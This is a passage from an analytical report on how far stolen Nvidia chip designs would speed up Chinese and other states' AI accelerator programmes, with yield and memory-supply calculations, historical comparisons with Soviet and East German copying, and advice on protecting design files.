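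Suppose, for illustration, that a programme needs 30 months to develop a new accelerator: 6 for the architecture, 12 for RTL and verification, 6 for physical design, and 6 for manufacture and testing. Stolen RTL saves 8 of the 12 months of RTL and verification work. The engineers then spend 3 months learning the code and replacing blocks they cannot use, and 2 more rebuilding the tests, so the net gain is 3 months. If the memory for the new chip would not have arrived until 3 months after the original finishing date, the gain is zero.

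### How many good dies come off a wafer

Accelerators use very large dies (the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer), and large dies suffer most from manufacturing defects. The example below is illustrative, but the die size is that of Nvidia's H100, 814 square millimetres. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across. If d is the wafer's diameter and A the area of a die, the usual approximation is:

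dies per wafer = πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

The first part divides the wafer's area by the die's area, which gives 86.8. The second subtracts about 23.4 for the incomplete dies around the edge, leaving 63 dies.

If defects fall at random, the share of dies with no defects is e^(−A·D), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die area, now 8.14 square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 44 percent, or about 28 good dies. At 0.3, it is under 9 percent, or 5 or 6 good dies.

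The same stolen design gives 28 good dies in the first factory and 5 or 6 in the second. Defect density depends on the factory's machines, recipe and staff, so only a better process lowers it.

Real yields are higher than this, because makers switch off faulty blocks and sell the rest of the chip. Nvidia's H100 has 144 main compute blocks, of which 132 work in the version most data centres buy. If a maker could tolerate any defect in half of the die's area, only the other half would have to be clean, and the yield at 0.3 defects would rise to about 30 percent, or 18 or 19 dies. The better factory would get 42, which is a little over twice as many, rather than five times as many.

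SMIC does not publish yields for its most advanced processes. The research organisation Epoch AI assumes, as an example, that 70 percent of Huawei's phone processors work. Their dies measure 137 square millimetres, so this implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that defect rate, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. JP Morgan estimated that an Ascend accelerator takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished package, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

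### What limits China's output in late 2026

Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators to data centres in China in the first half of 2026, compared with Nvidia's 678,000, according to figures from the market researcher IDC in Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026). Huawei's share of the market was 28% and Nvidia's was 34%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

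Counting chips overstates how close Huawei is to Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4 percent of Epoch's estimate for Nvidia's worldwide output, which is equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half the arithmetic of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

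The most convincing explanation for Huawei's low output is a shortage of HBM. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron may not sell advanced HBM to China. Before the American controls took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms had built up a stock of about 13 million stacks, of which Samsung had supplied 11.4 million, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026, and divides the year's Ascends by where their memory comes from:

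| Accelerator | Estimated units, 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably similar to the kind in phones |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM that smugglers brought in during 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM that smugglers brought in during 2026 |

The smuggling figures are guesses from the revenue of two distributors, and Epoch AI calls them highly speculative. The first row is also uncertain. Huawei says the 950PR uses its own HBM, and Tom's Hardware accepts this, but Epoch AI infers that the memory is a slower type because its speed is modest and a picture shows the modules too far from the processor for HBM. Either way, only about a sixth of the year's accelerators use HBM that anyone can trace to a Chinese factory.

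CXMT cannot quickly fill the gap. Tom's Hardware reports that only 20 to 30 percent of its most advanced HBM, HBM3E, is usable, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix, and that in tests it performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. The shortage is already raising prices for buyers. In September, Reuters' sources said that Chinese accelerators cost 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, and blamed memory prices. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000, according to CNews, a Russian technology site that relayed the report. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of them at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate for the year.

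Analysts disagree about whether wafers are also scarce. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would reach 60,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and argued that SMIC was no longer the bottleneck for Ascend. A simple calculation supports their argument. Each Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres, so the 1.07 million chips in the table need 2.14 million good dies. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, a wafer yields about 50 good dies, so Huawei needs some 3,500 wafers a month. Even at 0.5 defects per square centimetre, it would need about 9,000, or 15 percent of SMIC's estimated capacity.

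But Huawei is only one customer. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's 7nm capacity a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than design capability. According to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, SMIC ran at 93.7 percent of total capacity in the second quarter, a figure that includes its many older processes, and told customers to expect higher prices. The bank UBS cites both shortages and expects Chinese firms to ship 3.7 million accelerators in 2027 and 5.5 million in 2028, still 20 to 30 percent below demand, according to 聯合新聞網's *瑞銀：陸AI晶片規模將暴衝 本土廠商明年市占率超過八成*.

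Both accounts can be right if memory limits Huawei and wafers limit its smaller rivals. Cambricon, a Beijing designer, reportedly aimed to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* warned that meeting this target would depend on SMIC's capacity and yield. IDC's figures give Cambricon 5 percent of first-half shipments, or roughly 100,000 accelerators. It may ship more in the second half, but it already had a finished design and waiting customers, so it does not seem to have been short of RTL.

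For an assessment of stolen designs, it matters little which of the two shortages is worse, since a design file relieves neither.

### Sophgo: a design without a factory

Huawei has shown what a programme can do with a design and access to a better factory. TSMC made its first Ascend 910 accelerators until American rules cut Huawei off in 2020. Huawei then turned to SMIC, which had far less capacity and lower yields.

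In October 2024 TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, the successor to the 910, and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. The die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese designer of AI chips, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo reportedly shares a founder, Micree Zhan, with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. Sophgo's involvement surprised observers because Bitmain depended on TSMC, according to heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*.

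The arrangement worked because the American restrictions applied to named companies. Clarke explains in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that Huawei was on the restricted list and Sophgo was not. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei, and the Commerce Department added it to the list in January 2025.

Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million, which is about $170 a die at the higher count. The teardown is good evidence that TSMC-made dies reached Huawei's products, but the totals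 come from unnamed officials and outside modelling. No court appears to have ruled on Sophgo's role.

These dies kept the Ascend programme going. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, and say the numbers would have been much lower without TSMC's dies. Huawei owned the chip design, so it gained hundreds of thousands of accelerators through a front company's access to a factory, without design theft. Memory then became the limit, because the dies were of little use without HBM.

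An investigator who finds a state programme collecting foreign designs should therefore also look for a foundry customer that orders very large AI dies but has no obvious market for them. The American foundry rule of November 2026 targets this way of getting chips made.

### What each kind of file would add

Stolen RTL would save a Chinese designer much of the work of writing the code, but the physical design would have to start again. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production packs 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, and the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin packs about 224 million. The same logic would take up nearly twice the area at SMIC. The largest die that current machines can print is about 850 square millimetres, and Nvidia's main dies are already close to that. An engineer with Rubin's RTL would have to remove nearly half of the logic, or split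 the chip in two and design a fast connection between the halves. On-chip memory shrinks less than logic from one process to the next, so the actual increase in area would be somewhat smaller.

The team would also have to replace the parts that communicate with HBM, because Nvidia designed them for memory that Chinese firms cannot yet make in volume. If the first chips have a fault that needs new masks, the team would wait most of a year for the next ones because SMIC's production time is long. If the supply of HBM or wafers limits China's total output, a smaller company that succeeds with stolen RTL will mostly take supplies from Huawei or Cambricon. In that case, China would gain another accelerator model but make about the same number of accelerators.

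A stolen TSMC layout is less useful at SMIC, even though it looks closer to a finished product. It is tied to TSMC's rules and cells, and a recent one is also designed for EUV machines, which SMIC does not have. On its 5-nanometre process, TSMC uses EUV light to print the finest wires about 28 nanometres apart. SMIC's DUV machines can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. Splitting the pattern in two reduces the spacing to about 40 nanometres, and splitting it again reduces it to about 20. SMIC would therefore have to split the pattern twice for a layer that TSMC prints in one step. This is more difficult and works best with straight, evenly spaced lines. Engineers would have to redraw any part of the layout that doesn't fit that pattern, and every wire they move changes the chip's timing.

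A stolen design would be easiest to copy directly if it were made for TSMC's original 7-nanometre process, which also used DUV and which TechInsights thought SMIC's version closely resembled. SMIC would still have to reproduce the behaviour of TSMC's transistors and memory cells as well as their shapes. Huawei owned every file for its 910 chip, but it did not simply send the old layout to SMIC. Die photographs show that the 910B has fewer cores than the 910 and differs in other ways, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*. Since some 910B dies later turned out to be from TSMC, the photographs cannot show how much of the redesign SMIC's process required.

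Performance simulators and records of abandoned options may be worth more than RTL, because they do not depend on any foundry. Suppose a team has ten ways to arrange an accelerator's memory and needs three weeks to assess each. A rival's records that rule out six would save it 18 weeks, without any change at SMIC. Taking apart the finished chip would not reveal these records. SemiAnalysis relied partly on this reasoning in 2022 when it predicted that Nvidia's leaked files would help Chinese designers catch up.

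The records are less useful if the receiver faces different constraints. Nvidia can buy more HBM than any other company and has access to TSMC's best processes, so it may have rejected a design that saves memory but runs slower. That design might be the right one for Huawei. A team that relied on Nvidia's list of rejected designs without checking it could discard its best option. To check it, the team would have to rerun the simulator comparisons with its own yields and memory speeds, which takes much of the time it had hoped to save.

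Stolen Nvidia drivers and libraries could help Huawei with its weakness in software. Most AI programs run on Nvidia's CUDA, and Huawei's counterpart, CANN, is far less mature. Little of the driver code would suit Huawei's hardware, but library routines transfer better in principle because they contain clever ways of dividing up a calculation. Programmers had trouble moving these routines to Huawei's earlier Ascend chips, which apply each instruction to a long row of numbers that the programmer must arrange. With CUDA, programmers write code for one small task, and the hardware runs thousands of copies. The Ascend 950 can also work this way, according to Epoch AI, so Nvidia's library source code is probably easier for Huawei to use now than it was in 2022.

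Board and rack drawings, such as those that INC Ransom advertised, would help China the least. Chinese engineers already assemble servers in large numbers, and Huawei uses a different system design. Nvidia connects 72 GPUs in one rack with copper cables. Huawei connects 384 Ascends across 16 racks, using optical links between the racks, and has announced a system of 8,192. Nvidia's drawings might save a Chinese company months in building a dense, liquid-cooled rack, because Nvidia had trouble manufacturing its own, but the company would still need accelerators to put in it.

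### The argument that design is the real limit

One reason to worry more about stolen designs is that they could help improve the software for Chinese chips. Chinese buyers still prefer Nvidia, and Beijing has had to restrict Nvidia's chips to steer buyers towards domestic ones. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascends, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Better software needs no wafers and works on every accelerator already installed. If it raised the share of an Ascend's performance that customers get from 30 to 45 percent, Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators would do the work of 2.25 million. The extra 750,000 is about three times the number that Chinese HBM can support this year. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody publishes the real ones, but Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which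 the same Nvidia rack produced nearly five times as much text with one program for running models as with another.

Both programs in that test build on open-source projects, which anyone can study lawfully. Huawei has published many parts of CANN, and Exame reports that DeepSeek has released tools for running calculations on the Ascend 950, which other developers can build on to move their code. Analysts cited in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, a report in the state-run Global Times, say Chinese developers are also turning to compatibility layers, which translate programs written for Nvidia chips. Much of Nvidia's advantage came from years of seeing what failed when customers pushed its chips hard. A stolen compiler would contain some of the resulting fixes, but Huawei's chips fail in different ways. So the software argument is strong evidence that software matters,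 but weaker evidence that Nvidia's source code would solve the problem.

A second argument is that Nvidia gets more out of the same silicon. The two main dies of an Ascend 950 cover about 800 square millimetres, almost the same as the H100's single die, yet the H100 has twice the computing power. By published estimates, the TSMC process is only about a fifth denser than SMIC's. That leaves a factor of about 1.6 for everything else, including clock speed, power, the area Huawei spent on easier programming, and the quality of the design. If all of that factor came from design and Huawei could copy it perfectly, its 1.07 million Ascend 950s would gain the computing power of about 320,000 H100s. That would be a large gain for Huawei, equal to about 1.4 percent of Nvidia's output for the year. The true gain must be lower, because slower transistors account for some of the difference.

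Huawei's record also shows that design can get round a shortage. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering a request, when the chip reads the user's text and needs less memory speed, and that model now makes up half of Epoch AI's estimate. Smaller dies helped as well. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, a wafer holds enough good dies for about 7 accelerators of the 910C design, which used two dies of about 665 square millimetres. With the 950's smaller dies, it holds enough for 25 accelerators, each with 40 percent less silicon. According to The Straits Times, Huawei now plans to link up to 100,000 Ascends in one cluster and says its networking can make up for weaker single chips.

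These examples make it hard to claim that manufacturing alone decides the outcome. But no one has shown that Huawei used stolen files to find these solutions, and Nvidia's files may not have contained them, because Nvidia has never had to build a flagship accelerator around a weak foundry and scarce memory. A state short of good designers would gain more from a theft than China, whose designers already know how to work within these limits.

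The strongest argument against dismissing a theft because China has too little HBM this year is that this judgement might be wrong by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. Memory would then matter less and the performance of each chip more. A design stolen today would still be useful, because Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

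Files on packaging, heat and joining dies may help China more by 2028 than Nvidia's RTL, and TSMC and the packaging firms hold many of them. SMIC's next process will be only about 20 percent denser, so Huawei must get most of its planned fourfold improvement between the Ascend 950 and the 970 from larger dies and more of them in each package. From 2030 it also plans to stack logic dies in its Ascends, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking will make the yield problem worse, because both dies must work.

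The evidence suggests that manufacturing and memory will limit Chinese firms' output in 2026 and 2027. The firms sell nearly everything they can make, at rising prices, and still fall short of demand. This is a weaker guide to 2028, so an assessment of a theft should estimate the gain separately for each period.

### Iran, Russia and North Korea

The method gives a different result for states without a factory near SMIC's level. Russia's most advanced commercial production is at about 90 nanometres, at Mikron, on 200-millimetre wafers. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. A 90-nanometre process fits roughly 1.5 million transistors per square millimetre, so the H100's logic would cover about 53,000 square millimetres, or more than one and a half of Mikron's wafers, and no plausible amount of redesign would make that a usable chip.

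Russia has chip designers but is limited by access to a foundry, as Huawei was before Sophgo. The companies behind Russia's Baikal and Elbrus processors relied on TSMC until it stopped serving them in 2022. A stolen design is useful to Russia only if a front company can get a foreign foundry to make the chip. Iran and North Korea have no known factory that could make a modern accelerator, and they have fewer experienced designers.

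All three states can get accelerators only by buying finished ones, often through smugglers. The most useful files for them may be ones that would add little in China. Board diagrams and service software help technicians repair servers that the maker will not support. Driver source code could help keep old hardware running after updates stop, and leaked firmware keys could help a user defeat a location check. These gains keep a few thousand machines in use but are not enough to start a domestic chip industry.

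Weapons need much simpler chips. In March 2024 South Korea's intelligence service said that North Korean hackers had broken into two South Korean chip equipment makers and taken design drawings and site photographs. The service suspected that North Korea was preparing to make its own chips for satellites and missiles. Factories can make such chips with decades-old processes, so drawings of ordinary equipment might help North Korea more than the complete design of an Nvidia accelerator would.

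## Comparing the estimate with earlier state copying programmes

The Soviet Union and East Germany copied Western computers and chips for more than twenty years, and large intelligence services supplied them. Researchers can now check forecasts about stolen designs by comparing what the spies delivered with what the factories produced from it.

### The decision to copy IBM

According to *Soviet RYAD Computers*, a CIA study, the Soviet Union's computers in the mid-1960s were designed mainly for scientists, and the country lagged far behind in machines for running an economy. Soviet planners decided to build a family of compatible computers called Ryad. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined in 1969, and the CIA concluded that the final decision to follow IBM's System/360 apparently came the same year.

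According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, the planners hoped to save time and money. All the System/360 models could run the same programs, so a machine that obeyed the same instructions would be able to run years of IBM software. Soviet engineers could design their own circuits, as long as programs ran the same way on them. They later did the same with minicomputers from the American company DEC, and their SM-3 and SM-4 ran DEC's software unchanged. Two other models imitated a Hewlett-Packard machine but could not run its software, so they provided little of the benefit.

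The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compares the dates on which each original and its copy first appeared.

| Soviet copy | Western original | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Ryad-1 mainframes | IBM System/360 | 7 to 8 years |
| Ryad-2 mainframes | IBM System/370 | 7 to 8 years |
| SM-4 minicomputer | DEC PDP-11/40 | 5 years |
| K1804 chip | AMD 2901 | 6 years |
| K1810 chip | Intel 8086 | 6 years |
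| K1800 chip | Motorola 10800 | 7 years |

Ryad-2 came out as far behind IBM as Ryad-1 had, so copying one generation did not help the Soviet Union catch up on the next. Release dates also understate the lag. For mainframes, the CIA added about four years to it after accounting for quantity, quality and cost. DEC had installed almost 100,000 PDP-11s by the end of 1981, when Soviet officials were hoping to make 1,000 SM machines a year.

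### Copying the chips

Engineers copying a chip had to take it apart, trace its connections and redraw the design for their own factory. The CIA estimated that a Soviet team needed one to four years to do this for a microprocessor. Even a novice could start copying a stolen program at once.

The best-known copy was the KR580IK80A, a modified Intel 8080A. Its Soviet designers kept part of Intel's part number, according to the US Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The CIA found that Soviet engineers had adapted American designs to their own manufacturing processes instead of reproducing them exactly. They split many processors across several simpler chips because their factories struggled to make dense ones. Western companies using the same kind of transistor avoided such splitting because it was inefficient. Huawei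 uses smaller dies because of a similar weakness, but joins them in one package.

In one assessment, the CIA described all Soviet single-chip circuits as copies of American designs. It was more cautious in its 1985 report, which said that most Soviet microprocessors were probably copies and noted that an American firm had examined a Soviet chip in 1978 and found signs of original design work. The Soviet Union therefore had some capable designers, and its lag cannot have come only from a lack of drawings.

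Chipmaking equipment seems to have helped the Soviet Union more than chip designs did. The US Defense Department counted more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment that the Soviet Union had acquired, legally and illegally, since the early 1970s. It held this equipment largely responsible for cutting the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. The department wanted tighter export controls, so it had a reason to stress the equipment's value, but the CIA estimated a similar remaining lag in microprocessors.

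Having the machines was not always enough to reach planned output either. A Japanese company sold the Soviet Union a complete factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, an early kind of computer memory, along with documents detailed enough to build more such factories. The plant could make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5 percent of capacity. The CIA's report attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet metals. The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory in the year it handed over the plant.

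Low production also slowed learning. Companies outside the Communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. American manufacturers told the agency that producing in large volumes helped them quickly find which steps were ruining chips. Soviet factories had far fewer failed chips to study, so they took longer to find the causes.

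By 1985 copying chips was becoming less workable. The Defense Department warned that copying the next generation would mean tracing hundreds of thousands of connections, working out how they fitted together and mastering much more complex processing. Each copy would take longer, and the gap would widen. Even a constant lag was a disadvantage. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a copy that arrives six years late has an eighth as many as the newest original.

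East Germany's project to build a 1-megabit memory chip is a test case for this warning. The state-owned optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi, the state security ministry, for documents and samples in November 1986, and the Stasi's informants delivered manufacturing information and a sample in 1988. Zeiss presented its own prototype that September, when Japanese companies were already selling such chips in large numbers. East Germany never produced them on a comparable scale. Kristie Macrakis, a historian of the Stasi, called the country's computing effort "a fiasco" in comments to *Science* magazine that OODA Loop reproduces. She said easy access to secrets had discouraged investment in research.

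### Measuring what East German spies achieved

Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, measured the effect of the spying across East German industry. Their main source was SIRA, a Stasi database that survived the fall of the regime by luck. It lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989, with dates, code names and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign the items to 16 branches of industry. About two-thirds of the items they could assign concerned computers, electronics and office machines.

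They then calculated total factor productivity, the output that workers and equipment do not explain, for each branch in both Germanies. If espionage helped, the gap between East and West should have narrowed more in branches that had received more information in the preceding years. The comparison allowed for each branch's own research, measured by patent applications, and for how far behind it had started.

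The Stasi may have sent most of its spies after technology for industries the government already favoured, which would make espionage look more useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson dealt with this in two ways. In one, they counted only information from informants who were already active at the start of the period, since the Stasi could not have recruited them in response to later events. In the other, they used the gaps left when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the simple comparison. However, they could not tell why informants had stopped, and the second method would be less reliable if some did so because an East German industry no longer needed them. As a further check, they tested whether the stolen information predicted changes in the gap between West Germany and other developed economies, and found that it did not.

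In the published study, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without espionage the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. In the 2017 draft, West German industry was 189 percent more productive than East German industry in 1989, which makes East German industry about 35 percent as productive. On these figures, espionage raised East German productivity from about 30 percent of the West German level to 35 percent. In electronics, the branch that received the most stolen information, the draft gives a West German lead of 416 percent, which would have been 562 percent without espionage. East German electronics therefore gained considerably from espionage but still had less than a fifth of West German productivity.

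Most of the benefit of East German espionage came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, so the size of the theft INC Ransom claimed from Nvidia, 650 gigabytes, is a poor measure of its value. Espionage helped most in industries whose technology was closest to West Germany's. Chinese chip designers are much closer to Nvidia than East German electronics firms were to their West German counterparts, so they may get more from a good file.

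The study also concluded that espionage crowded out research, because patent applications fell when the inflow of stolen information rose. Companies cannot normally patent an idea they have copied, so the fall might partly reflect a change in the kind of work rather than a drop in research spending. Meyersson told *Science* that espionage is "a way to keep up" but not a way to become a world leader. Macrakis compared the results of East German high-technology espionage with what the government wanted and judged it a failure, while the economists compared them with what would have happened without spies and call it a success.

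Evidence from more recent thefts is harder to interpret. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) covers 164 cases of espionage against American companies, 80 percent of them to China's benefit. Victims' revenue and research spending fell by about 40 percent within five years, but there was no such fall where the thief failed to pass anything on. American exports in the affected industries fell by 60 percent over a decade, but Chinese exports showed no net gain. A victim's loss is therefore a poor guide to what the thief's country gained. Export figures can also miss the relevant gain, since China wants accelerators for its own data centres. The study includes only cases that became public, in many industries besides chips.

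### Gilli and Gilli on the difficulty of imitation

Many scholars of international relations have held that a country behind the leaders can catch up cheaply by using their research. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that this has become less true as military technology has grown more complex. Modern systems depend on tacit knowledge, which experienced people and teams have but documents do not capture, and on an industrial base of specialised suppliers, laboratories and test facilities. A country that lacks these has to build them before it can use a stolen blueprint, and the cost may cancel the saving.

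Their evidence is a comparison of two rivalries. Britain put the battleship *Dreadnought* into service in 1906 and made every other battleship obsolete, but Germany had a comparable ship three years later. China has had much more trouble matching American stealth fighters, although its hackers are widely believed to have stolen files on them. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the F-22. The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (2019) observes that, on this view, the first mover's advantage may be growing.

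International Security, which published the article, also printed an exchange between the brothers and two critics (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019, *Correspondence*). One objection to the comparison is that Imperial Germany was already one of the world's leading industrial powers, with its own steelworks, shipyards and gunmakers, while China started its fighter programme far behind the United States. These different starting points may explain some of the difference in speed. If so, imitation should get easier as China's industry improves, even if the technology keeps growing more complex.

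Chips also differ from fighters in ways that weaken the argument. A chipmaker can buy much of its industrial base from the equipment companies that supply its competitors. It can also hire engineers who have the tacit knowledge, as SMIC did from TSMC. And a buyer of AI chips can make up for weaker ones by using more of them, whereas a pilot in a worse aircraft may not survive. The argument fits better where China cannot buy the machine and has to build its own, as with the EUV prototype in Shenzhen.

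### The Soviet atomic bomb

Theft saved the Soviet Union time on the atomic bomb. Soviet intelligence obtained American bomb technology during the Second World War (Oleson, 2024). Its best-placed source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, who handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949.

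In 1951 a committee of the US Congress concluded that atomic spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which puts the saving at about two to three years. A Soviet test in 1951 supports that range, because the bomb was the programme's own design and was lighter and about twice as powerful than the copy of the American bomb it had tested in 1949. The scientists had been able to design a better weapon than the copy, but the leadership wanted one it already knew would work.

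The Soviet bomb programme could use the stolen design because it had excellent physicists and a government willing to pay almost anything. It also needed only a few bombs, and a bomb that worked in 1949 was still a formidable weapon years later. A chip programme has to make many thousands of working copies at a bearable cost, and its product loses value each time Nvidia releases a new chip. The Soviet Union was also very short of uranium, which the stolen design could not fix. Igor Kurchatov, who led the scientific work, reportedly thought that the uranium Soviet troops had found in Germany saved about a year. Stockpiled Samsung HBM later helped Huawei in a similar way, by easing a shortage of a key input.

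Fighter radar is another case where a stolen design helped because the thief already had the industry to use it. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18's radar saved about five years of development, and Soviet engineers based new aircraft radars on them. The officials had an interest in showing that the espionage had been useful, and the Defense Department acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate such savings.

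### Where China resembles the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union and its allies faced Western export controls under CoCom, a committee of Western governments that kept lists of embargoed goods. China faces similar limits on advanced machines, HBM and foundry services. Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years is close to the Soviet lag in minicomputers. But the CIA blamed that lag largely on how the Soviet economy worked, and China's economy differs in most of those respects.

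| Condition | Soviet Union, early 1980s | China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign machines | Mostly embargoed; agents diverted thousands | Factories bought DUV machines openly for years; EUV machines are unavailable |
| Volume | Tiny by world standards | Huawei alone may make about 1.5 million accelerators this year |
| Customers | Little feedback, slow repairs | Firms such as DeepSeek test chips and turn down ones that fail |
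| Incentives | Managers met quotas and avoided risk | Several designers compete for sales and for space at SMIC |
| Engineers | Able designers, in institutes separate from the factories | A large commercial workforce, some of it trained at foreign companies |
| Secrecy | Separate groups repeated each other's work | Much open-source software, but great secrecy around the EUV project |

These differences affect a forecast in opposite directions. China's engineers could understand a stolen design sooner than Soviet ones, and its factories could produce something close to it in quantity. A forecast that applied the Soviet record to China would probably underestimate what it could do with a good file. But China also needs stolen designs less, because its companies gain skill from high volume and customer feedback.

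China's position is closest to the Soviet Union's at the most advanced level, where China cannot buy the machines and has to recreate them in secret. The Soviet record suggests that China will get working copies some years late and take even longer to make them in volume.

The Soviet record also shows that copying a rival lets the rival choose the programme's designs, a disadvantage the four-step estimate leaves out. Ryad committed the Soviet bloc to following IBM for two decades. Huawei has avoided this by designing the Ascend 950PR around the memory and wafers it can get. If a Chinese company spent 2027 adapting Nvidia's Rubin to SMIC's process, Nvidia would probably have replaced Rubin by the time the copy was ready.

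## Protecting design files, firmware and keys

Most of East Germany's benefit from espionage came from relatively few good items, so a chip company should start by working out which of its own files a rival would most want. It cannot guard them all equally, because almost every protection slows the engineers who use the files every day or the suppliers who need many of them to make the product.

### Ranking files and dividing access

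A company can rank its files by asking who could use each one, how long it would stay useful and whether the company could repair the loss. Private signing keys whose fingerprints are in fuses belong at the top, because the maker cannot replace those keys. RTL for unreleased chips, verification tests and performance simulators come next. Rack drawings can rank lower, since a rival would still need accelerators to put in the racks. The ranking changes over time. For example, a document containing only a chip's specifications stops being secret when the company publishes them.

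Staff have to classify the files and argue over borderline cases. Companies often mark nearly everything confidential, so employees can't tell which files need special care. Reuters counted trade secrets on only 105 of the roughly 14,000 pages that Linwei Ding took from Google, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Even by the Justice Department's higher count, the trade secrets were a small part of what he took, and Google could have put much stricter limits on them.

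The next choice is how many people may open the most valuable files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, treats dividing people and information into compartments as the main defence for AI developers' research ideas. A chip design company can divide access by block, giving each engineer the full RTL of the blocks they work on but only a description of the connections and timing of the others.

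Suppose that 1,000 engineers work on a chip with 20 blocks. If everyone can read everything, there are 20,000 combinations of person and block through which code could leak. If 950 engineers can open two blocks each and 50 can open all 20, the number falls to 2,900. The 50 account for about a third of those combinations, and the company cannot remove their access because someone has to assemble and test the whole chip. Dividing access also slows the search for faults that span several blocks. Managers grant temporary access to fix such faults and then forget to withdraw it.

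### Working without local copies

Chip designers already run most of their tools on shared servers, so a company can keep the files there too and send engineers only a picture of the screen. An earlier RAND report, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, similarly recommends that AI developers store model weights (learned parameters) only on servers. A stolen laptop then contains none of the files, and the company can block copying, printing and file transfer. The drawbacks are delays on poor connections and trouble for contractors who need to use their own tools.

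People can get around this arrangement with a camera. Chen Li-ming, for example, photographed TSMC's documents in restaurants and private homes. A company can restrict its most sensitive work to approved places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend this as a defence against state-backed attackers, but many engineers would resent it.

Forgotten copies are another weakness. Engineers save test data on a spare machine or email a faulty file to a supplier, and those copies stay outside the protected servers. The thief who took AMD's graphics files in 2019 said she found them unencrypted on a hacked computer.

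### Watching for unusual access

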